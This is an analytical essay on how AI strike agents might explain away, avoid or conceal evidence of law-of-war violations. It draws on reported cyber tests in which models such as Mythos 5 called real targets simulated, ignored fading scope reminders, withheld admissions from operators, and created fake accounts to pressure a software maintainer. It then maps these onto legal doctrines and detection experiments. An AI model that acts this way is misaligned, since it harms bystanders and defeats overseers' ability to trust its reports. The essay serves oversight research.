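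Most of the loss came after a single turn, but the researchers did not report longer gaps, so it isn't clear whether the effect would eventually disappear. The replay may also exaggerate the decline. If the turns after the message came from the original run, they showed the agent carrying on as though it had never received the message, and the model may have treated that as evidence that the limit wasn't binding.

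Even so, the result is a problem for any plan that puts the law of war in an agent's opening instructions and relies on it for the rest of the mission. An agent that works for 20 hours will have thousands of lines of its own activity between the rule and the moment it fires. Repeating the rule right before each attack is easy and would probably help a lot. But in one replay out of ten the model continued even when the reminder came last, so the weapon also needs a separate mechanism that can block it from firing.

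This momentum is separate from self-attribution bias, since the reminder experiment measured whether the model kept acting, not how it rated its actions. The two could easily reinforce each other, because an agent that continues after a warning takes more actions that it later rates too favorably.

### What training contributes

Training can make a model argue around a rule. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to have different preferences. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Others each learned to recommend one kind of choice: the safe option, the risky option, the immediate reward or the delayed reward. They then gave each version written principles that called for the opposite behavior.

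As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and produced more of what Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. In one case the principles favored long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward, arguing in part that the person might not need the item in a year. The effect appeared whether training had favored caution or risk, so it does not depend on the model having learned something harmful. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from hiding one's reasons, since a model can faithfully record reasoning that is biased toward a conclusion.

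The experiment used an old, small model and entirely one-sided training that no serious developer would use. In the main version, the prompt also asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but the decline remained in most settings. For a strike agent, the risk would come from rewarding destroyed targets in training and adding the rules of engagement only later, in the prompt.

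Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training and found no single cause of its behavior. Its classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes of five recent models. The rate did not rise during training, though it probably would have if training had consistently rewarded the behavior. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model's reasoning included the argument that the tests wouldn't check for what it was about to do. The military counterpart would be skipping a precaution when the strike video would look the same with or without it.

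In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that those tasks were simulated, because the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure. Armed forces can't train a strike agent by having it carry out real attacks, so almost everything it saw before its first operation would also be simulated.

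A clearer contributing factor is the omission of training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had a few early tasks of this kind. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, the company continued training from a midpoint version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a biased-reasoning scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the midpoint version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained on the broader set about 2.8.

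The equivalent for a strike agent would be training missions in which the correct outcome is to return without firing. If every simulated mission contains a lawful target, the agent may learn to choose among buildings without considering whether any of them is lawful to strike.

### Newer models

On the same scale, most of the older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 over 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic did not track this behavior closely while training them, so the improvement seems to be a side effect of other changes. The decline was not steady, since Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, well below the later Mythos 5.

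Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. It took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs modeled on the incidents, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. It also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Based on a wider audit, Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model shows less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5.

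When the newer models did take harmful actions in the simulated runs, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was fake. Their behavior is hard to interpret because a model that recognizes a simulation may be reasoning well, but these runs don't show what it would do if it mistook a real company for a simulation.

The newer models may also recognize tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the company's report on the still newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, readings of its internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. The drop in biased reasoning is probably real, because it is large and because adding the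 impossible tasks lowered the score directly. Its size outside tests is unknown.

The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged biased reasoning almost every time they were asked about the Mythos 5 transcript, while Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time. But the newer models were judging another model's run, and Anthropic warns that they might answer differently about their own.

### From cyber tests to strikes

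Nobody has published such comparisons for an agent in armed conflict, so we can only infer from a few cyber tests how they apply to strikes. Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for an office assistant but not very reassuring for a strike agent, whose ordinary use is to attack. But a strike agent's operators would presumably tell it which targets were in scope, and the cyber prompts did not include that information.

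The excuse "this is an exercise" carries over most directly. Armed forces rehearse with the same software and maps they use in operations, so an agent could find plenty of support for it. The excuse also removes any reason to report, since an exercise has no victims. Telling the agent that an operation is live would help, but the cyber agents were also given a clear statement about their situation, and it was false. A closer parallel may be a briefing that wrongly states that all civilians have left the area. An agent that trusts the briefing could explain away every later sign of civilians. A simple safeguard against the exercise excuse, at least, is to require a report whether or not the agent thinks the strike was real, since a needless report from an exercise does little harm.

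The tests also produced a claim similar to "everyone inside is a fighter." In 24% of the simulated runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or other parties it encountered were bots or actors. A strike agent could similarly accept that it hit an occupied building but reclassify the occupants as fighters, despite the rule that people count as civilians when their status is in doubt.

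This excuse can also hide evidence that something went wrong. In version A of the invented strike, the gap between nine deaths and a forecast of two was reason enough to report. If the agent decides afterward that seven of the dead were workshop staff and counts them as fighters, the remaining two deaths match the forecast and the reason to report disappears. The agent should therefore compare the forecast with the number of people killed whose status it had not established before the attack.

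The argument that the list is out of date is harder to dismiss, because no-strike lists do contain errors. But an old list may omit a clinic that has opened as well as include one that has closed. An agent that uses the list's age only to discard inconvenient entries is reading the evidence selectively. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it concluded that the internet was fake, although its own idea of the year was probably out of date. An agent with an old list could likewise treat a new clinic entry as an error because the entry doesn't match its copy.

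In version B, the agent might leave the message unopened and log that updates on this feed usually repeat old entries, which could be true. Reviewers can test such an excuse by checking whether the agent applied it evenly. If it dismissed a clinic entry because the entry was three weeks old, they can check the age of the intelligence that placed a workshop in the building. Anthropic describes motivated reasoning as reaching conclusions that suit the task and "shift if the task is different", so reviewers can also give a fresh copy of the model the same file with a different task, such as finding places that need protection. If the copy marks the building as a possible clinic, the original agent's task probably shaped its reading.

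## Honest error, willful blindness and concealment in law

An agent that never received a warning, one that received a warning but didn't open it, and one that hid a warning may all report that they found nothing wrong. Courts have long distinguished such cases among people, because a defendant who says "I didn't know" may be honestly mistaken, may have avoided finding out, or may be lying. The doctrines they use have exact elements, which a reviewer can compare with an agent's record even if nobody would put the agent on trial.

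### Mistakes of fact and of law

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of a crime only if they committed its material elements "with intent and knowledge", unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends an act if they mean to do it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware of an existing circumstance, or of a consequence that will follow if events take their normal course.

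A gunner who destroys a clinic, believing it is a barracks, intends to fire and to destroy the building but does not know it is a clinic. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, such a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a sincere but careless gunner may escape conviction even though the attack breached the duty to verify targets.

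Mistakes of law rarely excuse anyone. Under the same article, being wrong about whether a type of conduct is a crime is no defense. A mistake of law can excuse a person if it negates the mental element of the crime, or if the person obeyed an order under the narrow conditions of Article 33: they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

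Lawyers disagree about when a legal mistake negates the mental element. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, quotes the scholar Gerhard Werle's view that an attacker needs to know only the facts that give a person protection, such as that the person is not fighting. Heller argues in *Mistake of Legal Element, the Common Law, and Article 32* that the drafters meant to excuse some people who misunderstand a legal element of the crime, because they do not act "knowingly" with regard to that element. Suppose a soldier knows that a man is a civilian cook for the army but wrongly believes that this makes him a combatant. The soldier would be convicted under Werle's view but might not be under Heller's.

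### Willful and reckless attacks

Under Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians and killing or seriously injuring them is a grave breach, the Protocol's term for the most serious violations. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a reckless attacker also acts wilfully. It took its definition from an ICRC commentary, which describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The definition does not cover someone who is negligent because they never think about the consequences.

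Many European legal systems call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*. It requires a person to be aware of a risk and to reconcile themselves to the result. Recklessness in English and American law requires only that they knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk, though the two standards usually cover the same people.

*Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) argues that the tribunal had weak legal support for this rule. In its study of customary law, the ICRC says that war crimes can be committed recklessly, but it cites only one judgment. That case concerned a Bosnian prison camp where guards beat detainees, some of whom died hours or days later. Guards normally have no military reason to use force against a prisoner, whereas soldiers in battle may use force and often must do so under uncertainty. The Galić judges adopted the ICRC commentary's definition without examining it,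 and the commentary supports that definition partly by citing itself.

The criticism of the sources is persuasive. The argument based on the difference between prisons and battlefields is weaker, because an attacker who accepts a one-in-three chance that the people below are civilians also disregards the treaty's rule on doubt.

The International Criminal Court has moved away from recklessness as a basis for guilt. A panel of its judges read *dolus eventualis* into Article 30 in January 2007 (Badar 2009, *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*), but later panels rejected that reading. Massingham and McKenzie write in *Weapons reviews* that prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused wanted the prohibited consequence or knew that it was "virtually certain". Someone who launches an autonomous weapon while aware of a 15% risk that it will hit civilians would probably not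 meet that standard.

US Army lawyers use a different test, which Meier and Hill (2018) explain in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*. Under guidance the Army issued after the Kunduz attack, a soldier is liable for specifically intending to violate a targeting duty. A soldier can also be liable for an unintentional error if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion and the soldier was culpably negligent in the circumstances as they appeared at the time. Each targeting duty comes with a duty to assess information, such as by taking reasonable steps to identify a target as lawful. Meier and Hill, one of them an Army adviser on the law of war, also think Central Command was wrong to suggest that only intentional acts can be war crimes. They argue that in a war between states, wantonly negligent and extensive destruction of protected property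 can be a grave breach.

### Willful blindness

*Origins of Willful Blindness and Its Applicability on International Criminal Law* (Alencastro Moya and Torraguitart, 2021) describes the 1861 English case of a Mr. Sleep, who had government copper bolts marked with an arrow. He could be guilty only if he knew the bolts belonged to the government. The judge overturned his conviction because the jury had not found that he knew this or that he had deliberately shut his eyes to the fact. The idea of deliberately shutting one's eyes became the doctrine of willful blindness.

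The leading American definition comes from a dispute over deep fryers. A company called Pentalpha copied a fryer made by its competitor SEB. It chose a model sold overseas, where products usually carry no US patent markings, and then asked a lawyer whether it could sell its own version without telling the lawyer that it was a copy. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) held that a defendant is willfully blind if two conditions are met:

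1. The defendant subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The court treats a willfully blind person as having knowledge. A reckless defendant knows only of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the justices rejected that test as too loose. They still upheld the verdict, because they could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

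Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that willful blindness "is not knowledge". A person can think a fact is highly probable and still sincerely conclude that it is false. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because juries can't see into anyone's mind and already infer knowledge from conduct, including attempts to avoid evidence.

It is doubtful whether the doctrine of willful blindness applies at the International Criminal Court. Porro (2017) explains in the lecture *ICC Statute Article 30(3)* that a literal reading of Article 30 requires actual awareness, which excludes a person who thought a fact likely but chose not to confirm it. The Rome Statute's rule for civilian superiors supports this reading. It covers a superior who "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing crimes, so the drafters knew how to describe something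 close to willful blindness and left it out of Article 30. Alencastro Moya and Torraguitart found that earlier international tribunals had used the doctrine explicitly only for crimes against humanity.

### Concealment

International criminal law has no general offense of hiding a suspected violation. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be responsible for crimes committed by forces they failed to control properly. This applies if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or repress them or to submit the matter to the authorities. Article 28 therefore reaches some cover-ups, but only where there was an underlying crime.

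National law addresses concealment more directly. Under Article 107 of the US military's criminal code, which punishes false official statements, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. Article 131b, on obstruction of justice, covers wrongful acts intended to impede criminal or disciplinary proceedings that the accused had reason to believe someone would face. A separate federal statute covers anyone who knowingly conceals or falsifies a document to impede a federal inquiry, even one that has not begun.

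These offenses apply to different kinds of misleading report. "No-strike check complete, no protected sites" is a false statement if the agent had read about the clinic. If a report gives the time, the target and the number of dead but omits the clinic, every line may be true, so the rules on obstruction and on concealing records fit better.

Each of these offenses depends on what the person knew and intended when reporting, which can differ from what they knew when they fired. An agent in version A's position could attack in good faith at 14:10, learn about the clinic at 18:00 and leave it out of a report at 19:00. That omission would be concealment even though the strike was an honest error.

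### Violations that nobody meant to commit

Most of these doctrines concern whether a person should be punished, not whether an attack broke the law of war. A violation can occur without a guilty mind, as at Kunduz. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* therefore warns against confusing a commander's duties under the law of war with those under the Rome Statute. *War Torts* points out that, as a result, autonomous weapons could commit serious violations for which no human is criminally liable, and proposes holding states accountable for the harm.

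An honest error can therefore still be a reportable incident, and whoever reports an incident doesn't have to know the state of mind behind it.

### Classifying the invented strike

**Version A is a mistake of fact.** The agent could not have learned about the clinic, so it lacked the awareness that Article 30 requires. The strike is still worth reporting because the death toll was unexpected.

**Version B is at least reckless, and may be willfully blind.** The agent noted that the update "might" concern the building, but willful blindness requires a high probability. If the message heading named a district with 20 buildings and gave no other clue, the chance that the update concerned this one was about 5%. If the heading named a plot with two buildings, the chance was 50%. Courts have not put a number on "high probability", but 5% is surely too low. It is still enough for recklessness, because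 no commander could justify even a 5% risk of hitting a protected site when opening a message would remove that risk.

The other condition in *Global-Tech* is also open to argument, because Pentalpha actively misled its lawyer, while the agent in version B only left a message closed. Some US appeals courts accept an intentional failure to investigate as deliberate avoidance, so an omission can count. Leaving the message closed is avoidance if the agent did so because the message might stop the strike, but not if it did so because a faulty scheduler put the message at the bottom of the queue.

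Meier and Hill offer a way to avoid both difficulties by extending the Nuremberg ruling on List's unread reports to no-strike lists. A soldier who intentionally or through culpable negligence failed in a duty to check the list may be unable to plead ignorance of its contents. Reviewers would then need to establish that the agent's procedures required the check, not what probability it assigned to the clinic's presence. According to Meier and Hill, the Kunduz investigators never determined whether anyone had a legal duty to check the list manually.

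**Version C is deliberate concealment** if the agent left the update out of its report in order to mislead. The strike itself is harder to classify. The agent knew about the clinic, but it may have been aiming at the workshop upstairs. In that case, it accepted that the strike was certain to harm the clinic as a side effect, which raises questions about proportionality and the special protection of medical sites. If the agent had no real evidence of a workshop, the attack would look much more like one directed at a clinic.

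In Version D, which is new, the agent reads the update at 11:35 and correctly records that a working clinic occupies the ground floor and that nobody is using it for military purposes. It wrongly believes that a drone workshop upstairs ends the clinic's protection and removes any need for a warning. It fires at 14:10, puts all these facts in its report, and classifies the strike as lawful and not reportable.

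This is an honest legal error. Article 32 would probably not help a human who thought that attacking such a clinic was permitted. Heller's argument would give them a better defense, because they misunderstood the clinic's legal status, which is part of the definition of the crime. In reporting, this error is easier to correct than the others, because any military lawyer who reads the report will notice the clinic. But someone has to read the reports that an agent has marked as not reportable.

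### Whether an AI agent can have a guilty mind

These doctrines use words such as "knew" and "believed" to describe people, and many lawyers think it is a mistake to apply those words to a machine. Weigend (2023), in *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?*, concludes that criminal liability requires conscious moral agency, which autonomous weapons lack. On this view, the inquiry should focus on the people who built, bought and used the system.

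Scharf and Bazzy (2026) develop this position most fully in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so commanders would be liable if they should have known about unlawful strikes and failed to act. Developers and procurement officers would also count as commanders when they shape the choice of targets. An operator who relied on a faulty recommendation would have a defense only if the reliance was a reasonable mistake of fact. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow punishment without fault, because international criminal law has traditionally required a moral element for serious crimes.

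Scharf and Bazzy's proposal has gaps that follow from its starting point. Command responsibility makes a superior answer for a subordinate's crime, but a robot that can't form intent may not be able to commit one, as an article on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out. Scharf and Bazzy also want to use the Rome Statute's rule on accessories, under which someone can be liable for contributing to a group's crime. That rule applies to a "group of persons acting with a common purpose", and the accused must aim to further the group's criminal activity or know of its intention. A machine without intentions can't share a common purpose or have a criminal intention for the accused to know about. Courts would have to stretch both doctrines, as Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge when they call for judicial adaptation.

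Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that the "should have known" standard presumes a level of understanding that commanders of autonomous systems may not have. Kwik's *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law rewards users for neglecting their duty to monitor autonomous weapons. If a weapon has killed civilians once, a user who investigates learns of the risk and can be blamed for the next incident, while a user who doesn't investigate can still claim ignorance. An agent that reports little would help such a user stay ignorant.

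In version B, an inquiry limited to humans would ask who set the agent's priorities and whether anybody knew that it skipped updates. The answers might reveal a negligent developer. But if nobody knew, the inquiry would find, as in version A, that no human was aware of the clinic. It would miss that the agent had a warning and did not use it.

A functional approach could record that fact without claiming that the agent is conscious. It would examine what information the system represented, how that information affected its behavior, and whether it would have acted differently with other information. The law already does something similar with companies. The Supreme Court found Pentalpha, a company with no mind of its own, willfully blind based on what its president knew and did. Kennedy's observation that juries infer knowledge from conduct also supports this approach.

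The comparison is limited because Pentalpha's president was a human being whose knowledge the court could attribute to the company, and an AI agent may have nobody in that role. Pacholska avoids this problem because her approach does not depend on mental states. She proposes that if states ever field lethal systems that can change their own rules of operation, the law should treat those systems as agents of the state, much like its organs, so that their conduct is the state's. This would make the state responsible for the strike, but it would not establish whether the system avoided information.

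A functional reviewer would look for a pattern to decide that for version B. Suppose the agent opens 95% of updates that might improve its aim but only 30% of those that might cancel an attack, and both kinds take equally long to read. A crowded queue can't explain the difference, so avoidance is the better explanation. If the agent opens 60% of both kinds, it has a general problem with its queue. The agent's own log entry is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its behavior. Reviewers can also run experiments in which they change the information available to the agent and observe what it does.

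A third approach is to ignore mental states and judge whether the conduct met an objective standard. The Galić test for proportionality and the Army's information duties already work largely this way, and they produce the clearest result for version B. A reasonable system would have opened the update before firing, so the agent's conduct fell short. That conclusion doesn't depend on what the language model believed or how well its excuse is written.

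The same simplicity makes this approach a poor way to decide what to repair. An agent that avoids bad news would get the same verdict as one with a broken scheduler, although the first needs retraining and the second needs a software patch. In version C, the approach would show which line is missing from the report, but not whether the agent left it out deliberately or a program dropped it while shortening the log.

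The dispute is partly about different decisions. An objective standard is enough for deciding whether to report the strike, and it is the safest basis because it depends least on the agent's account of itself. Only humans should face criminal punishment, at least under present law, because Weigend's objection is strong there and imprisoning software would achieve nothing. The functional approach is needed for deciding what to do with the agent and how far to trust its other reports, neither of which requires showing that it deserves blame.

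### Where motivated misclassification fits

An agent that argues away the signs of a violation looks willfully blind from the outside, because in both cases the unwelcome fact never affects the decision. The two differ in law because willful blindness requires a belief, at the time, that the fact is highly probable. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American legislatures, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist".

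Suppose the agent suspects at 13:00 that the update concerns its target. At 13:10 it reasons that updates on this feed usually repeat old entries, and by 14:10 its estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 1%. When it fires, it no longer has the suspicion that willful blindness requires. It may not even be reckless, since it no longer believes the risk is substantial. On a strict reading, it has made a mistake of fact and is less culpable than the agent in version B, which at least kept its doubt.

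That result seems wrong, and the law partly addresses it through its rules on self-inflicted incapacity. Article 31 of the Rome Statute excuses people who were too intoxicated to control their conduct, but not if they became intoxicated voluntarily while knowing, or disregarding the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime. In that case, guilt depends on the earlier choice to become intoxicated. A court could likewise look back to 13:10 and ask whether the agent reasoned carelessly because the answer suited its task. But people usually know when they are drinking, whereas biased reasoning can feel like ordinary reasoning to a person, or read like it in a machine's case. No court appears to have extended the rule this far.

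For now, motivated misclassification fits best as an unreasonable mistake of fact. Whatever the agent ended up believing, it breached the duty to take reasonable steps to assess information. Reviewers should treat the misclassification as willful blindness instead if the record shows that the agent remained suspicious, for example if it wrote that the clinic could be ignored but chose a route that kept the building's entrance off camera.

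### What each classification changes

The classification determines what has to be repaired and how many of the agent's earlier reports are still reliable.

| Finding | What to repair | What happens to the agent | Earlier strikes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error of fact (version A) | The link that lost the update | It returns to service once the link works | Those made while the link was down |
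| Honest legal error (version D) | Its understanding of the rule on clinics | It stops attacking near medical sites until retrained and tested | Those near medical sites |
| Motivated misclassification | How it weighs evidence against its task | Its command withdraws it for retraining | Those in which it explained away a warning |
| Willful blindness (version B, if proved) | Its avoidance of unwelcome information | Its command withdraws it for retraining | Those made with a relevant message unopened |
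| Deliberate concealment (version C) | Its reporting, and perhaps the whole model | Its command withdraws every copy | All of them |

Suppose the agent has carried out 400 strikes and reviewing each one takes two working days. If the link was down during 12 strikes, version A requires 24 days of review. If 30 strikes were near medical sites, version D requires 60 days. Version C requires reviewing all 400 strikes, which takes 800 days, because an agent that hid one clinic may have hidden others, and reviewers can't use its reports to choose which strikes to check. They would have to start with sensor data, message logs and complaints that the agent could not edit.

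Retraining would not help the agent in version A, which reasoned correctly from the information it had, and might make it worse by teaching it to distrust good information. Retraining suits version D best, because testers can write clear questions about clinics and check the answers. It is also urgent in that case, since every copy of the model probably misreads the rule in the same way. Retraining is riskiest after concealment. If the agent learns only that reviewers punish the omissions they catch, it may conceal more carefully, and its reports would look just as clean as those of an agent that had become honest.

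A command can withdraw an agent without proof of guilt. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt because a conviction takes away someone's freedom, but a command can suspend software on a 10% suspicion of concealment and restore it a week later. Investigators should also find out whether a person told the agent to leave the update out, because that person could be guilty of making a false official statement even if the agent can't be.

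## Experiments that separate error, avoidance and concealment

To choose the right repair, researchers need to know what an agent knew and how it used that knowledge. The agent's own account is weak evidence of either. Researchers can get better evidence by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded episode, often after editing its context. If the agent made an honest error, correcting the information should correct its behavior. If it is avoiding unwelcome facts, it should skip easy checks and carry on until a fact is impossible to overlook. If it is concealing something, its statements should depend on who will read them.

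The evidence again comes from cyber tests, namely the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 and a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5's attack from two points, one while the model was exploring which systems it could reach and one just before it committed to its plan. Researchers edited the latest output to make those systems look more real or more fake, then let the model take five turns.

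At the later point, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns when it saw signs of a real system, and in about 11% when it didn't. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns whether or not it saw those signs. At the earlier point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, and the signs had no clear effect. In one rerun, it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

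The 88% is the share of reruns that mentioned the target might be real, not the probability that it was real. A model that raised its estimate from 1% to 10% might say "this could be real" almost every time and still think a simulation far more likely. At the end of these reruns, researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Only 17% of answers acknowledged that they might after realistic evidence, 10% without edits, and 3% after fake evidence. The margins of error for the 17% and 10% figures overlap.

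Even so, honest error is a poor explanation. A 10% chance of attacking a stranger is a good reason to check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. It was not completely indifferent, though, because it never continued with its original plan when researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Avoidance fits this pattern best, because the model dismissed every sign that left room for doubt and dropped its plan only when it was told explicitly that the host was real.

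The unreleased research model behaved differently. Researchers reran it from the point where it had come across a real company's name and wrote the first words of its reasoning. It backed off in every rerun where they wrote that the situation was real, in 14% where they wrote something neutral, and in none where they wrote that the internet was simulated. Its actions followed its stated belief, so the fault lay mainly in how it reached that belief. When its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target.

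In version B of the invented strike, reviewers could gradually make the unopened update's heading more specific. An agent with a faulty queue should open the update about as often as before, and one that misjudged the update's relevance should open it more often. If the agent opens the update less often as the heading points more clearly to a clinic in its target, the agent is avoiding the news.

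### Changing the permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers asked during its attack whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the company had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% that someone had built the system for the exercise, and 25% that the company was real and unrelated. It gave these estimates only when asked. When researchers replayed key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in 1.5% of reruns.

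Anthropic then changed what the model could see. Without edits, the model acted against the company's system in 69% of reruns. The rate was 67% when it saw a registration record showing that the business was years old, 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and zero when the operator prohibited it. The published percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition, which would mean counts of 33, 32, 11 and 0. The model scanned the system, tried to bypass its login or changed data in ten of the unedited reruns, but in only one of the reruns with the access notice.

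A mistake about permission explains these results well, since more evidence that the company was real did not correct the model's error. A strike agent could make the same mistake if it recognized a clinic but assumed that whoever assigned the target had cleared it. Clearer images would not help, but an explicit prohibition probably would, at least for a while. Its effect might not last, because the effect of the scope reminders faded after a few turns.

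Opus 4.7 inferred permission from the company's name, which resembled its fictional target's, and from its ability to reach the system, so it would be too generous to call this an honest legal error. An attacker who reasons this way about a building has not checked who cleared it for attack.

### Asking who gave permission

Direct questions are the easiest test to run, and a follow-up question can reveal more than the first. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. In one exchange, it first expressed 95% confidence that it was authorized, then listed actions it should not have taken, including one that had probably deleted a real user's record.

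An agent that made an honest error should be able to name its source, even if the source was wrong. In version A of the invented strike, it could cite the no-strike list it loaded and the list's date. If the agent never checked, it has no source to cite, and its claim fails as Opus 4.7's did. A concealing agent may give a better answer than either because it has a reason to prepare one, so reviewers should compare any source an agent names with the message logs.

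The second question was leading, though, because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, which made the expected answer fairly obvious. Since some models give too much weight to criticism, Opus 4.7 might have conceded even if someone had authorized the attack. Researchers could check this by adding a genuine authorization to the transcript and repeating the question. If the model still conceded, its concessions would not be evidence.

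Hypothetical questions have a different weakness. A commander who asks an agent whether it would strike a clinic will probably get the answer "no", but will learn little about whether it would recognize one. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model wrote that it would not take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by describing its targets as simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

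### Asking in private

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 about possible harm in a private note that its operators supposedly would not read. Admissions that its actions might do real harm rose from 13% to 27%.

This test bears most directly on concealment, because an honest mistake should produce the same answer for every audience. If the private answers were sincere, the model withheld about half of its admissions when it expected operators to read them (1 − 13/27 ≈ 52%). Anthropic considers the effect modest. Even in private, the model acknowledged no harm in 73% of its answers, so withholding explains at most a small part of its behavior.

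The word "private" may also lead a model to admit things it was not concealing. Models learn from text in which people confess things in diaries and confidential notes, so a private setting might make a confession a more likely continuation. A control would ask about a harmless action under both conditions. If admissions of harm doubled there too, the original result would be weak evidence of concealment.

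A military that used this test would also be lying to its own agent, since somebody does read the note. The test could stop working once later models have learned about it from published accounts. An agent that has learned to distrust messages about who is reading may also distrust a true message that an operation is live.

### Comparing statements with internal activity

Researchers can also look for doubts that a model doesn't state. Anthropic used two tools on Mythos 5. One measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The other, a natural language autoencoder, turns internal activity into a short English description.

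Activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was real. The researchers also found repeated signs of rationalization in 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated.

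If the model had believed the simulation story, its internal activity should have matched its words, so these mismatches count slightly against an honest error. Anthropic calls the evidence weak, partly because the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up content. There may also be a harmless explanation, because a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text when a model is writing an argument for continuing. The researchers found no reliable signs of this kind in answers where the research model admitted that its targets were real and stopped. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the comparison doesn't rule out the harmless explanation.

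An internal sign of "real" also may not mean that the model believes its situation is real. A model that reads a genuine payment page may represent the page as real while still treating the scenario as staged. For a strike agent, such readings could justify a closer look at the logs, but they are too uncertain to support a finding of concealment.

### The AISI investigation

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer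 into approving it. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined what the agent could have concluded from the information it had. They started from a summary of the agent's earlier work, which its software had written shortly before the attack on the maintainer continued. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people.

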